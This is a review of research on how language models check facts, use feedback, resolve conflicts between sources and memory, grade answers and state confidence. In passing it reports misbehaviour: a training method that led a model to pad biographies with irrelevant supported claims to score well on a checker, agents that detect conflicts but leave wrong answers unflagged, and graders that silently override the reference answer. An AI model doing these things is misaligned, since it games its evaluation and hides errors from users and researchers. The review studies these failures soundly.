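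Some claims are too vague to have a single right verdict. *NewsBench* (2026) gives the example of a claim that "most states" openly criticise the structure of the UN Security Council. Experts can reasonably disagree about what counts as enough support for "most". The benchmark's experts reached an agreement score of only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the errors counted against a checker are therefore disagreements about what the claim means.

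### Where a search check fails

A search check needs a useful query, a page with the relevant fact and a correct reading of that page. If the first two each succeed 90 percent of the time and the third 95 percent, only 77 percent of true claims will be marked as supported. The losses were far larger in the DeepFact test, where SAFE recognised only 40.6 percent of the supported claims, mostly because it tended to reject a claim when it found no evidence.

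A search query can contain the mistake it is meant to test. Searching for "Battle of the Boyne 12 July 1690" will tend to bring up pages about the annual 12 July parades, whereas "date of the Battle of the Boyne" leaves the answer open. More queries do not necessarily help. Zhao and colleagues found many duplicates among SAFE's search results, and BAFE did better with one search than SAFE did with five.

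The page a checker consults may not mention the fact being checked. In one biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, a model correctly wrote that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore, an older checker that looks at a single Wikipedia page, marked the claim as unsupported because it appears on the film's page but not on Flaherty's. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) describes a checker that can answer "Unknown" as well as "Right" or "Wrong", so a failed search doesn't count as evidence against a claim.

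Search engines return short extracts that may leave out an important qualification. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a system, FaStFact, that collects longer passages to avoid this. But reading more can also lead a system to approve unsupported claims. In the DeepFact test, a research agent called GPT-Researcher recognised 98.9 percent of the supported claims, though a third of the claims it approved were unsupported. It tended to accept pages on the right topic even when they didn't confirm the detail.

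Several pages may have copied the date 12 July from the same source, and SAFE has no step that checks for this. Identical wording or a shared citation suggests copying, and tracing the citations may lead to a single original. A letter from someone who was at the battle would be much better evidence than another copy.

The choice of tools also affects the verdict. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of training models to be more factual, using a checker similar to SAFE. Changing the checker's evidence source or judging model affected the scores more than any of the training methods did.

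Amatya and colleagues also removed claims that were supported but irrelevant, which lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 points for every method that produced long answers. Zhao and colleagues had dropped SAFE's relevance step because they saw no completely irrelevant claims in models' answers. The two findings may differ because of training. One of the methods Amatya and colleagues tested rewarded supported claims even when they had nothing to do with the question, and 36 percent of the resulting biographies contained such claims. A relevance step may be unnecessary for ordinary answers but essential once developers train a model to score well on the check.

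### Using feedback that is correct

To correct an error, a model must both find it and fix it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares how often models fixed flawed responses with and without being told what was wrong. On responses with deliberately added flaws, a large model succeeded 86.3 percent of the time without feedback and 95.6 percent with it. A small model rose from 42.7 to 77.9 percent. Much of the small model's difficulty was therefore in finding the flaws, but it still failed to fix more than a fifth of the responses when told what was wrong.

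In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten more attempts at questions they had got wrong. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The models included Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the nine sets of questions covered maths, science and general knowledge.

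Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. On the AIME maths competition, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below what they would have scored had they used all the sound feedback. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 points. Even these results overstate how well the models revise, because they were asked to revise only wrong answers and so could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

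Detailed feedback helped. Maverick reached 96.5 percent on GPQA with explanations, compared with 85.9 percent when it was told only that its answer was wrong. The questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would reach the right one by its fourth attempt, but models often returned to the same one or two choices. Making them avoid their earlier answers improved accuracy but did not close the gap.

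Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also had a language model classify the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never fixed. It attributed 63 to 100 percent of them to failure to use clear and accurate feedback, depending on the test and whether Claude used extended thinking. The researchers call this "feedback resistance", but a model may understand the feedback and still be unable to act on it. This is especially likely on factual questions, because a hint that withholds the answer can't supply a name the model never learned. A web page usually states the name, so the experiment may underestimate how well models would use search results.

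*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that a simple program can check, so the feedback was sure to be accurate. In one set, the model had to write a text with an exact number of words while keeping certain phrases. The other two sets had rules about where particular words must appear, or about the number and length of sentences. After each draft, the program listed every rule that the text still broke. Each of 19 models attempted 480 tasks per set, with up to eight revisions.

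| Percentage meeting every rule | Exact length | Word placement | Sentence rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| **Gemini 3.6 Flash** | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| **Qwen3 32B** | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| **Qwen3 1.7B** | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

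The two leading models almost always succeeded, so at least some language models can use exact feedback. Llama 3.1 8B did far better than the larger Qwen3 32B, so size alone doesn't explain the differences between models. The scores include drafts that were right the first time, but better drafting was not the main reason for Llama's lead over other small models. When Llama and three other models revised the same drafts, Llama finished 42.5 to 77.1 points ahead.

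Depending on the set of tasks, 79 to 90 percent of failed runs contained an exact repeat of an earlier draft. To test whether the old drafts were causing the repetition, Jiang, Liu and colleagues deleted them from the prompt, leaving only the current draft and its feedback. On length tasks where Llama 3.1 8B had started repeating itself, this made it 42 percentage points more likely to produce a new draft at the next step, but raised its final success rate by only 10.8 points, to 21.7 percent.

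These tasks concern the form of a text, so they are weak evidence of how often a model will correct a false date. They are more like fixing a program that fails a test or a proof that Lean rejects, where the feedback is definite but the model has to work out the correction. A search result often contains the correction (for example, a page may give 1 July as the date of the Battle of the Boyne), but the model must first decide whether to trust the page over its own memory.

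## Experiments in which sources contradict the model

To test whether a model follows a source or its own memory when the two conflict, researchers first ask it a question without any source and record its answer. They then ask again with a passage that gives a different answer, and record which answer the model gives. For example, a model that correctly dates the Battle of the Boyne to 1 July 1690 might receive an invented article that puts it on 12 July. Some recent studies also record whether the model's response mentions the contradiction.

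A single answer is weak evidence of a belief, since the model may have guessed. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked some of its questions twice, once as an open question and once with a list of options, and kept those on which the two answers matched. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) required the model to give the same answer under several wordings and to reject the alternative.

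Most of these experiments give the model a false source, so it succeeds by keeping its own answer. A model that ignored every source would get a perfect score. In ordinary use, the source is often right and the model's memory is out of date, and ignoring the source would then leave the error uncorrected.

### Why models seem stubborn in some studies and compliant in others

Some early studies found that models kept giving the answers they had learned in training when a document contradicted them, while others found that models readily adopted the document's answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes much of this disagreement to differences in experimental set-up. Its experiment used 450 questions, many of them about films and books, and added one false sentence to each, such as one naming the wrong director.

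| Percentage of answers that followed the false sentence | Sentence alone | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| **DeepSeek V3** | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

(The last column covers 100 of the questions.)

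When instructed to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence almost every time. When instructed to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the first three rarely followed the false sentence. A study that used only one of these instructions would have found that those three models almost always follow the document or almost never do, depending on the instruction.

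In the middle column, the model had answered the question earlier in the conversation. Jeripity Venkata interprets the lower figures as a sign that the earlier answer competes with the document. But the prompt also warned that a new source disagreed, which may explain part of the difference. DeepSeek's low figure overstates its resistance, because the model gave neither answer in about a quarter of cases.

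Models resisted more when they knew the fact well. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 accepted the false sentence for 94.6 percent of questions about the most obscure subjects and 71.0 percent of those about the best known, as measured by Wikipedia page views. (The paper's discussion mistakenly gives 94.6 percent for the well-known ones.)

The plausibility of the source matters too. Sun, Bai and Dredze gave GPT-5.2 a passage but told it to answer from its own knowledge. It scored 89.2 percent when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7 percent when the passage supported a plausible alternative, and 71.8 percent when the alternative was far-fetched. In one example, about the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible alternative attributes them to Mars's gravity and the far-fetched one to a dance party.

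When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with far-fetched passages than with passages that matched its existing knowledge. The model therefore appears to defer to the passage in the first test and resist it in the second, but in both it failed to follow an instruction about which source to use.

A model can score low on these tests without giving false answers. The questions and the plausible passages come from the same collections, in which two or more answers to a question have real support. A model that changes its answer after reading such a passage may be disobeying the instruction, but the new answer may still be reasonable. This may partly explain why GPT-5.5 was so much better at ignoring false sources in the Jeripity Venkata experiment, where each source was a single invented sentence.

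Sun, Bai and Dredze also compared two ways of strengthening a passage: adding an explanation of why it contradicted the model's view, or repeating the passage until it was about as long as the version with the explanation. When the task was to follow the passage, repetition worked about as well as the explanation, or better. A model that responds to repetition could therefore give too much weight to copied web pages.

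### Silent and flagged adoption

A model that follows a false document can still help the user by pointing out the contradiction. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) measured how often models do this. They selected 86 exam questions on health, psychology and economics that each of five models answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time. For each question, a language model wrote a convincing document in favour of a wrong answer.

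In one question, an 18-year-old arrives at hospital with a stab wound to the chest, very low blood pressure, swollen neck veins and no audible heart sounds. The right next step is to drain the fluid around the heart. The false document recommends draining the space around the lungs instead, and dismisses the patient's normal breath sounds as hard to judge during a noisy resuscitation.

In the first test, each model read a document, wrote two to four sentences of justification and chose an option. Luo and colleagues also used two older sets of conflicting documents. Every prompt contained a contradiction, but only about a third of responses pointed it out. The models usually chose the false answer, except on one of the older sets, whose claims are more obviously false.

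In silent adoption, the most common failure, the model follows the document without noting a conflict. In flagged adoption, which was most visible in Gemini and Qwen, the response mentions the conflict but still gives the document's answer. Flagged adoption is less harmful because it gives users a reason to check. Luo and colleagues also consider it the more promising failure to fix, since the model has already detected the conflict.

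Every model was much more likely to keep the right answer in responses that pointed out the conflict. A model that has learned a fact well is likely to do both, so this does not show that pointing out the conflict helped.

Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the justification written for the user. Many chat products hide the reasoning by default, so their users would not see those mentions. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the conflict far more often in the justification. If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a conflict, that is therefore weak evidence that the model missed it.

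The second test used realistic requests. In the stab wound case, the user wanted help with either personal study notes or an emergency department's treatment protocol. Claude refused more often than the other models, while GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error. Only Claude and GPT-5.4 were less likely to do the task when the stakes were higher.

The five models also rated the plausibility of each document. As the average rating rose, the share of responses that pointed out the conflict fell from nearly all to about 25 percent. The comparison is partly circular because the same models rated the documents and took the test, so a model that misses an error will tend to rate the document as plausible and give no warning. The result is still a concern, because users are also least likely to notice a subtle error. The models occasionally warned about documents based on the right answer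 too, so a warning does not prove that the source is wrong.

### Agents that notice a conflict and then drop it

Agents work in many steps, so they have more chances both to notice a contradiction and to lose track of it. Sun and colleagues tested five agents, each combining a language model with software that lets it use tools such as web search. In the planted-conflict test, an agent received a question and two passages that contradicted each other. In the control, both passages supported the correct answer.

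The agents' accuracy fell sharply when sources contradicted the model. OpenHands, a general-purpose agent running GPT-5, fell from 73 of 125 questions correct (58.4 percent) to 4 (3.2 percent). Three other agents started between 39 and 65 percent and ended between 3 and 6.5 percent. The fifth, Claude Code, has no result because Claude showed no firm belief on the sampled questions.

The scoring probably explains much of this fall, so these figures probably overstate how often the false passage misled the agents. In the *Task Matters* version of this test, a complete answer had to give both passages' answers. Sun and colleagues scored the responses by text matching and with a language model instructed to reject any response that left out a reference answer. If the text matching followed the same rule, a response that gave only the true passage's answer would count as wrong. Nemotron, a smaller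 agent, got only 3 percent right, yet in 68 percent of its wrong answers it told the user about a specific disagreement.

Results look very different with partial credit. Sun, Bai and Dredze scored their two-passage test with F1, which combines the share of a response's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it includes. A response that gives one of two expected answers and nothing else scores 67 percent on F1, but zero under a rule that requires both. GPT-5.2's F1 score was 59.7 percent when the contradiction was plausible.

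Sun and colleagues also define three measures of how an agent handles a conflict. One of them, Identify, measures whether the agent named a specific conflict or missing fact before its final answer. It is also an F1 score, so it falls when the agent overlooks conflicts or reports them on control questions.

Among runs in which the agent recognised a conflict, Solve is the share in which it then made a new tool call, never repeated an identical call, and finished properly. The attempt counts whether or not it succeeds.

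Escalate is the share of wrong final answers to conflict questions in which the agent told the user about a specific disagreement or alternative. Saying only "I don't know" does not count, so an agent can abstain and still score zero.

The researchers also used harder tasks in which the agent had to find evidence itself. They chose questions that the model had answered wrongly from memory and stood by when asked again. On BrowseComp, whose questions take long web searches, Claude Code scored 90.0 percent on Identify but 0 on Escalate. It got about 52 of its 116 questions wrong and did not warn the user in any of those cases.

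Nemotron got 91.7 percent of its BrowseComp questions wrong and warned the user in 41.0 percent of those wrong answers. That leaves about 54 wrong answers without a warning per 100 questions, compared with 45 for Claude Code. The comparison is rough because the two agents faced different questions, but it shows that a more accurate agent can leave fewer unmarked errors even if it never warns the user. Some other scores depend on very few answers. For example, Claude Code's Escalate score of 50 percent on GAIA, another set of research tasks, is one answer out of two.

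In runs that ended with a wrong answer, the right answer most often first appeared in the first tenth of the run. Sun and colleagues conclude that agents detect conflicts early but do not follow up. Claude Code's scores on BrowseComp fit this conclusion, but mentioning the right answer is weaker evidence than recognising a conflict, because an agent might list it among several candidates without realising that it contradicts anything. The required answer format may also explain some of the missing warnings, since an answer that is only a name or number automatically counts as having no warning.

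The researchers then added an instruction to name any conflict and admit remaining uncertainty, while still giving an answer. On MoNaCo, whose questions draw on many documents, the GPT-5 agent's Escalate score rose from 1.6 to 60.7 percent, while its accuracy fell from 30.1 to 23.2 percent. Accuracy fell even more on the control questions, which had no conflicts, from 50.2 to 37.3 percent.

On BrowseComp, the same agent's correct answers fell from 15 to 12 out of 51, but its wrong answers without a warning also fell, from about 35 to 27. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer without a warning does. A difference of three questions could easily be due to chance, and Sun and colleagues did not test whether the losses in accuracy were statistically significant.

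GPT-5 also judged whether an agent had noticed a conflict or warned the user. On 50 final answers, its judgments matched the majority of three human raters 72 percent of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 85.3 percent of the time. The sample included many difficult cases, so GPT-5 may do better on ordinary ones.

### When the source is right

The harder research tasks also test whether a model changes its answer when it should, because the model started with a wrong answer and could find the right one on the web. Accuracy on these questions is therefore a recovery rate. Claude Code corrected about 64 of its 116 false beliefs on BrowseComp, and OpenHands with GPT-5 corrected 15 of 51. These rates understate how readily agents accept a correct source, because the failures include cases in which the agent never found a good one. A matching harm rate is not available because the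 control questions include both questions the model first got right and questions on which it had no firm belief.

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) supplied the passages themselves, so the model didn't have to search for them. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents along with the question. Each of the 2,250 questions had an original passage and a misleading version in which a language model had, for example, swapped a name or changed a date.

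One experiment compared an ordinary prompt with a five-step conflict check. In the check, the model gave the passage's answer, gave its own, compared the two, judged the claim behind any conflict, and chose a final answer.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, percentage right | Original passage | Altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary prompt** | 84.9 | 63.0 |
| **Conflict check** | 67.2 | 78.1 |

Without a passage, Gemini got 44.7 percent of answers right and 55.3 percent wrong. With the ordinary prompt, the original passages raised its accuracy by 40.2 points, so it must have corrected at least 73 percent of its wrong answers. The conflict check helped it resist altered passages but lowered its accuracy on the original ones by 17.7 points, presumably because it rejected true claims.

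Which prompt is better depends on how often the passages are accurate. The two prompts would score the same if 46 percent of passages were accurate, but at 95 percent the ordinary prompt would score 83.8 percent and the conflict check 67.7 percent. A test with only altered passages would favour the conflict check, even though it is the worse choice when the search engine usually returns accurate passages.

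The conflict check is most useful when the source is badly misleading. Chen and colleagues took 500 questions that people often get wrong and gave Gemini the common misconception about each as its only source. Gemini answered 15.0 percent correctly with the ordinary prompt and 62.0 percent with the conflict check. They did not test it on these questions without a source, so the result does not show how many of its errors the misconceptions caused.

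The written conflict check did not always seem to determine the answer. When the researchers inserted a line stating that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the passage, Gemini's accuracy on altered passages fell from 78.1 to 28.0 percent. The same line made little difference to three Claude models, although the check had raised their scores by 2.2 to 4.6 points. The written comparison may therefore have contributed little to their improvement. Gemini's drop is also ambiguous, because the model may have treated the line as an instruction to trust the passage.

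Chen and colleagues' main results do not show how often models change their answers without good reason either. Gemini did better with altered passages than with none, so many of those passages must still have contained useful information.

The Jeripity Venkata experiment comes closer, and it includes the same Gemini model. In one condition, the prompt repeated the model's earlier answer and then gave the false sentence. Gemini followed the sentence in 96.2 percent of cases when its earlier answer was right and 97.9 percent when it was wrong. Among the five models, only Llama kept its right answers significantly more often than its wrong ones, following the false sentence in 56.6 percent of cases when it had been right and 83.0 percent when it had been wrong. Switching from a wrong answer did not correct the error, because the new answer was also false.

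Gemini therefore made at least 73 percent of the justified changes in one experiment and 96 percent of the unjustified changes in the other. This doesn't mean that it prefers false sources, because the false sentences stated an answer outright, whereas some of Chen and colleagues' questions required the model to combine several facts. But these figures are no evidence that Gemini changes its answer more readily when the source is right. Testing that would require giving the model true and false sources for the same questions, and reporting results separately for the questions it first got right and wrong.

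### Graders that override the reference answer

Many of these experiments use language models as graders, which can face a knowledge conflict themselves if the reference answer contradicts their memory. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 graders by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. For example, if the new reference dates the Battle of the Boyne to 12 July, a grader that follows it should accept "12 July" and reject "1 July".

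The largest losses came on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the researchers picked the wrong reference at random from answers of the same type.

| Percentage of answers graded correctly | Original reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 97.6 | 95.3 |
| **Qwen-3-30B, with reasoning** | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| **GPT-4o** | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| **Qwen-3-30B** | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 96.0 | 36.2 |

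Half of the answers matched the reference, so a grader that rejected everything would score 50 percent. Most of the graders' errors were rejections of answers that matched the incorrect reference. Llama scored below 50 percent, so it must also have accepted some answers that contradicted the reference.

The loss in accuracy almost disappeared when the replacement reference matched a grader's own belief, so the graders could follow the procedure in those cases. Lee and colleagues describe the weakness as common to all the graders and find that larger models have it too. But GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four sets of questions, and the reasoning version of Qwen lost far less than the ordinary one. The problem may therefore be much smaller in newer reasoning models.

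Sun, Bai and Dredze found a similar failure without changing the reference. They asked whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". One model also said yes, but repeated its source's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked the response incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Across 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between the humans.

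Objecting to motor oil is reasonable, but the grader's task was only to decide whether the answer matched the reference. If the grader reported its objection separately, researchers could use it to find errors in their answer key, but silently overriding the reference can make a model look worse at following a source than it is. To make such overrides less likely, Sun and colleagues showed the grader that judged correctness only the response and the reference, not the question.

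## Measurements of confidence before and after checking

A search that confirms a date doesn't change the model's answer, but it should make the model more confident. A search that finds nothing should make the model less confident. Counting right and wrong answers doesn't measure these changes, so researchers also score the model's confidence in each answer.

### Scoring confidence

Suppose a model gives ten answers, states 90 percent confidence in each, and gets six right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bands, usually ten, by stated confidence and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. It then averages the gaps, weighting each by its band's share of the answers. Here all ten answers fall in one band, so the ECE is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.30.

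The Brier score looks at each answer separately. It is the average of

(*q* − *c*)²

where *q* is the stated confidence and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one contributes 0.9² = 0.81. The Brier score is therefore (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33. Lower is better for both measures.

A model that stated 60 percent confidence in every answer would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not show which four answers were wrong. A third measure, AUROC, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

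| Confidence in ten answers, six of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90% for all ten** | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| **60% for all ten** | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| **80% for five (four right), 40% for five (two right)** | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| **90% for the six right, 80% for the four wrong** | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

A model's stated confidence can match its average accuracy but barely help to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model in several ways to state its confidence. On maths problems, one version had an ECE of only 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508, which is close to chance. It was right about 83 percent of the time and had apparently learned to state roughly that figure for every problem.

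### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, so one way to estimate its confidence in an answer is to average or multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens. But this estimate depends on how the answer is worded. If a model gives "1 July 1690" and "July 1, 1690" a probability of 45 percent each, it is 90 percent sure of the date, but the estimate for either wording is only 45 percent.

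Reasoning also inflates the probability of the final answer. Once a chain of thought has settled on 12 July, the model does little more than copy when it writes 12 July as its answer, so the probability is close to 1. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports an ECE of 0.36 for answer probabilities on HotpotQA, although they ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.72). Probabilities taken from the reasoning itself can also be misleading. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) reports that much of their signal comes from the length of the chain, since shorter chains are more often right.

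The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage, which also works with commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available. Small models tend to give unreliable percentages. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-following models with 3 to 9 billion parameters usually state nearly the maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong, and token probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better.

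A model's internal activity may indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity. The signal for stated confidence pointed in an almost unrelated direction, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation).

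A third method measures agreement among repeated samples. With self-consistency, the confidence is the share of samples that give the most common answer. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, extends the idea to longer texts by comparing each sentence with other responses to the same prompt. It treats a sentence as suspect if the other responses contradict it or fail to support it.

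Semantic entropy, from Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (also 2023), first groups answers that mean the same thing. If group *i* contains a share *pᵢ* of the samples, a simple version is

−Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Suppose six of ten samples give 1 July, in three wordings used twice each, and the other four give 12 July in one wording. The entropy is 0.97 bits if the samples are grouped by meaning. Treating each wording as a separate answer would raise it to 1.92 bits and make the model look much less certain than it is.

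Agreement may be a better measure of confidence than token probabilities for reasoning models. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared the two on models that handle both images and text. Reasoning usually made token probabilities less well calibrated, but it made agreement better calibrated in all 16 comparisons.

### Errors that every sample repeats

When a model repeats the 12 July mistake in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be if all ten were right. More samples don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of how often the model outputs 12 July. A model that gives this wrong answer 95 percent of the time will give it in all ten samples about 60 percent of the time. With a thousand samples, about 95 percent will agree on the same wrong date.

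Agreement therefore detects guesses, such as the three invented birthdays, but not mistakes that the model has learned firmly.

*When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) comes closest to measuring how often this matters, but it uses token entropy, which is how spread out the token probabilities are, instead of agreement. It tested six models with up to 14 billion parameters on GAIA, whose tasks require tools. Nearly half of the low-entropy predictions were wrong.

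Repeated sampling can also show that a model's stated confidence levels contradict one another. If one sample gives 12 July with 90 percent confidence and another gives 1 July with 90 percent, the total is 180 percent, though at most one date can be right. Damani and colleagues found totals above 100 percent on tests unlike the training data, even in a model they had trained to be calibrated.

### Whether long reasoning improves stated confidence

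*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base. It reports that the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On the trivia test TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for its ordinary counterpart, although their accuracy was almost equal (72.7 and 71.8 percent).

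The researchers also stopped the reasoning at intervals and asked each time for an answer and a confidence level. In one example, the model's answer was always the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes, but its confidence changed. It rose when the model recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him. Across the trivia questions, the reasoning models' confidence generally became more accurate as their reasoning progressed, but the ordinary models' confidence did not.

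To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues edited the chains of thought from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and asked the model again for its answer and confidence.

| TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| **Full chain** | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| **Without the part assessing confidence** | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| **Without hedges such as "maybe"** | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| **Without alternatives and backtracking** | 0.161 | 0.734 |
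| **No chain** | 0.150 | 0.689 |

When its reasoning was edited to keep only the steps that supported its answer, a model was slightly worse calibrated than with no reasoning. This suggests that reasoning improves calibration because the model considers alternatives. But the edit also removed the evidence against the answer, so the result may show only that a one-sided argument is more persuasive. Adding "Wait" to make models think longer did not reliably improve calibration.

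*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models with versions trained on examples of long reasoning, and with versions that had also gone through reinforcement learning. It found that the benefit depended on the questions.

| ECE | Ordinary model | Trained on reasoning examples | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14B, competition maths** | 0.760 | 0.342 | 0.222 |
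| **32B, competition maths** | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| **DeepSeek, competition maths** | 0.570 | – | 0.136 |
| **14B, SimpleQA** | 0.625 | 0.719 | 0.705 |
| **32B, SimpleQA** | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
| **DeepSeek, SimpleQA** | 0.515 | – | 0.324 |

(B means billion parameters. The DeepSeek models are V3 and R1.)

Much of the improvement in calibration on maths could come from higher accuracy alone. After training on reasoning examples, the 32B model answered 65.7 percent of questions correctly, up from 9.7 percent. If a model always stated 85 percent confidence, that change in accuracy would lower its ECE from about 0.75 to 0.19. The 32B model's AUROC also rose, from 0.695 to 0.813, so the model did get better at recognising which answers were right.

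On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, the smaller reasoning models' calibration got worse or stayed about the same. These models also largely stopped saying "I don't know". On SimpleQA and another factual test combined, the number of "I don't know" replies from the 32B models fell from 2,492 to 76 after training on reasoning examples. The trained version correctly answered only 3.7 percent of the extra questions it attempted. Expected calibration error (ECE) leaves out unanswered questions, which favours models that abstain when unsure. However, the smaller reasoning models trained on examples were also worse calibrated on the questions that every version attempted.

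The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had an ECE of 0.042 on TriviaQA, where it got 73 percent right, and 0.702 on SimpleQA, where it got 7 percent right. These figures imply that its average confidence was between 69 and 77 percent on TriviaQA and probably about 77 percent on SimpleQA. The prompts differed, but the model seems to have stated about the same confidence on both tests, and this happened to be close to its accuracy on the easier one.

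Zeng and colleagues also had each model answer first and assess its confidence in a second turn. On SimpleQA, this improved the calibration of all three ordinary models but worsened that of all five reasoning models. R1's ECE rose from 0.324 to 0.551. On FreshQA, a factual test that includes questions with false premises, the same procedure improved calibration for most of the models.

More recent work also suggests that longer reasoning may not help. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that allowing more reasoning could raise confidence faster than accuracy, but limits the claim to small models and questions designed as traps. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Lacombe and colleagues in which accuracy fell sharply with longer reasoning while confidence stayed high.

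The training reward is probably part of the explanation. When Finlay and colleagues rewarded their 30B model only for correct answers, its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 52.6 to 57.4 percent, but its expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.298 to 0.418. A reward that ignores confidence doesn't train a model to lower its confidence, however long the model reasons.

### Search engines and code interpreters

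A search can make a model more accurate and also more confident in its remaining mistakes. Xuan and colleagues found this in a pilot study for *The Confidence Dichotomy*, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They tested the model in three settings: without a tool, prompted to use one, and trained to use one through reinforcement learning. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for maths. They compared the model's stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three settings.

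| Confidence when wrong (accuracy in brackets) | No tool | Tool by prompt | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural Questions, search** | 0.879 (15.5%) | 0.901 (34.3%) | 0.948 (43.1%) |
| **HotpotQA, search** | 0.859 (18.7%) | 0.911 (22.4%) | 0.967 (27.4%) |
| **AIME 2024, code** | 0.968 (12.2%) | 0.915 (4.4%) | 0.868 (18.2%) |
| **AIME 2025, code** | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.904 (5.8%) | 0.879 (19.8%) |
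| **MATH-500, code** | 0.971 (63.4%) | 0.913 (48.6%) | 0.890 (77.0%) |

Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the tools fail. A program can crash, which signals an error, whereas a search nearly always returns pages, and the model may treat finding pages as finding the answer. This is plausible, but the pilot study does not separate this effect from others, because the kind of question changed along with the tool. Confidence on maths also started at 97 percent, so it had little room to rise. Even after it fell, confidence in wrong answers was still nearly 90 percent.

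Overall calibration can improve even when a model becomes more confident in its wrong answers. If the model's confidence on Natural Questions averaged about 88 percent without search, its expected calibration error (ECE) was roughly 0.72. After the model was trained to use search, its ECE was 0.528, because accuracy had risen so much. Its answers became more trustworthy overall, but its wrong answers were less likely to be marked by low confidence.

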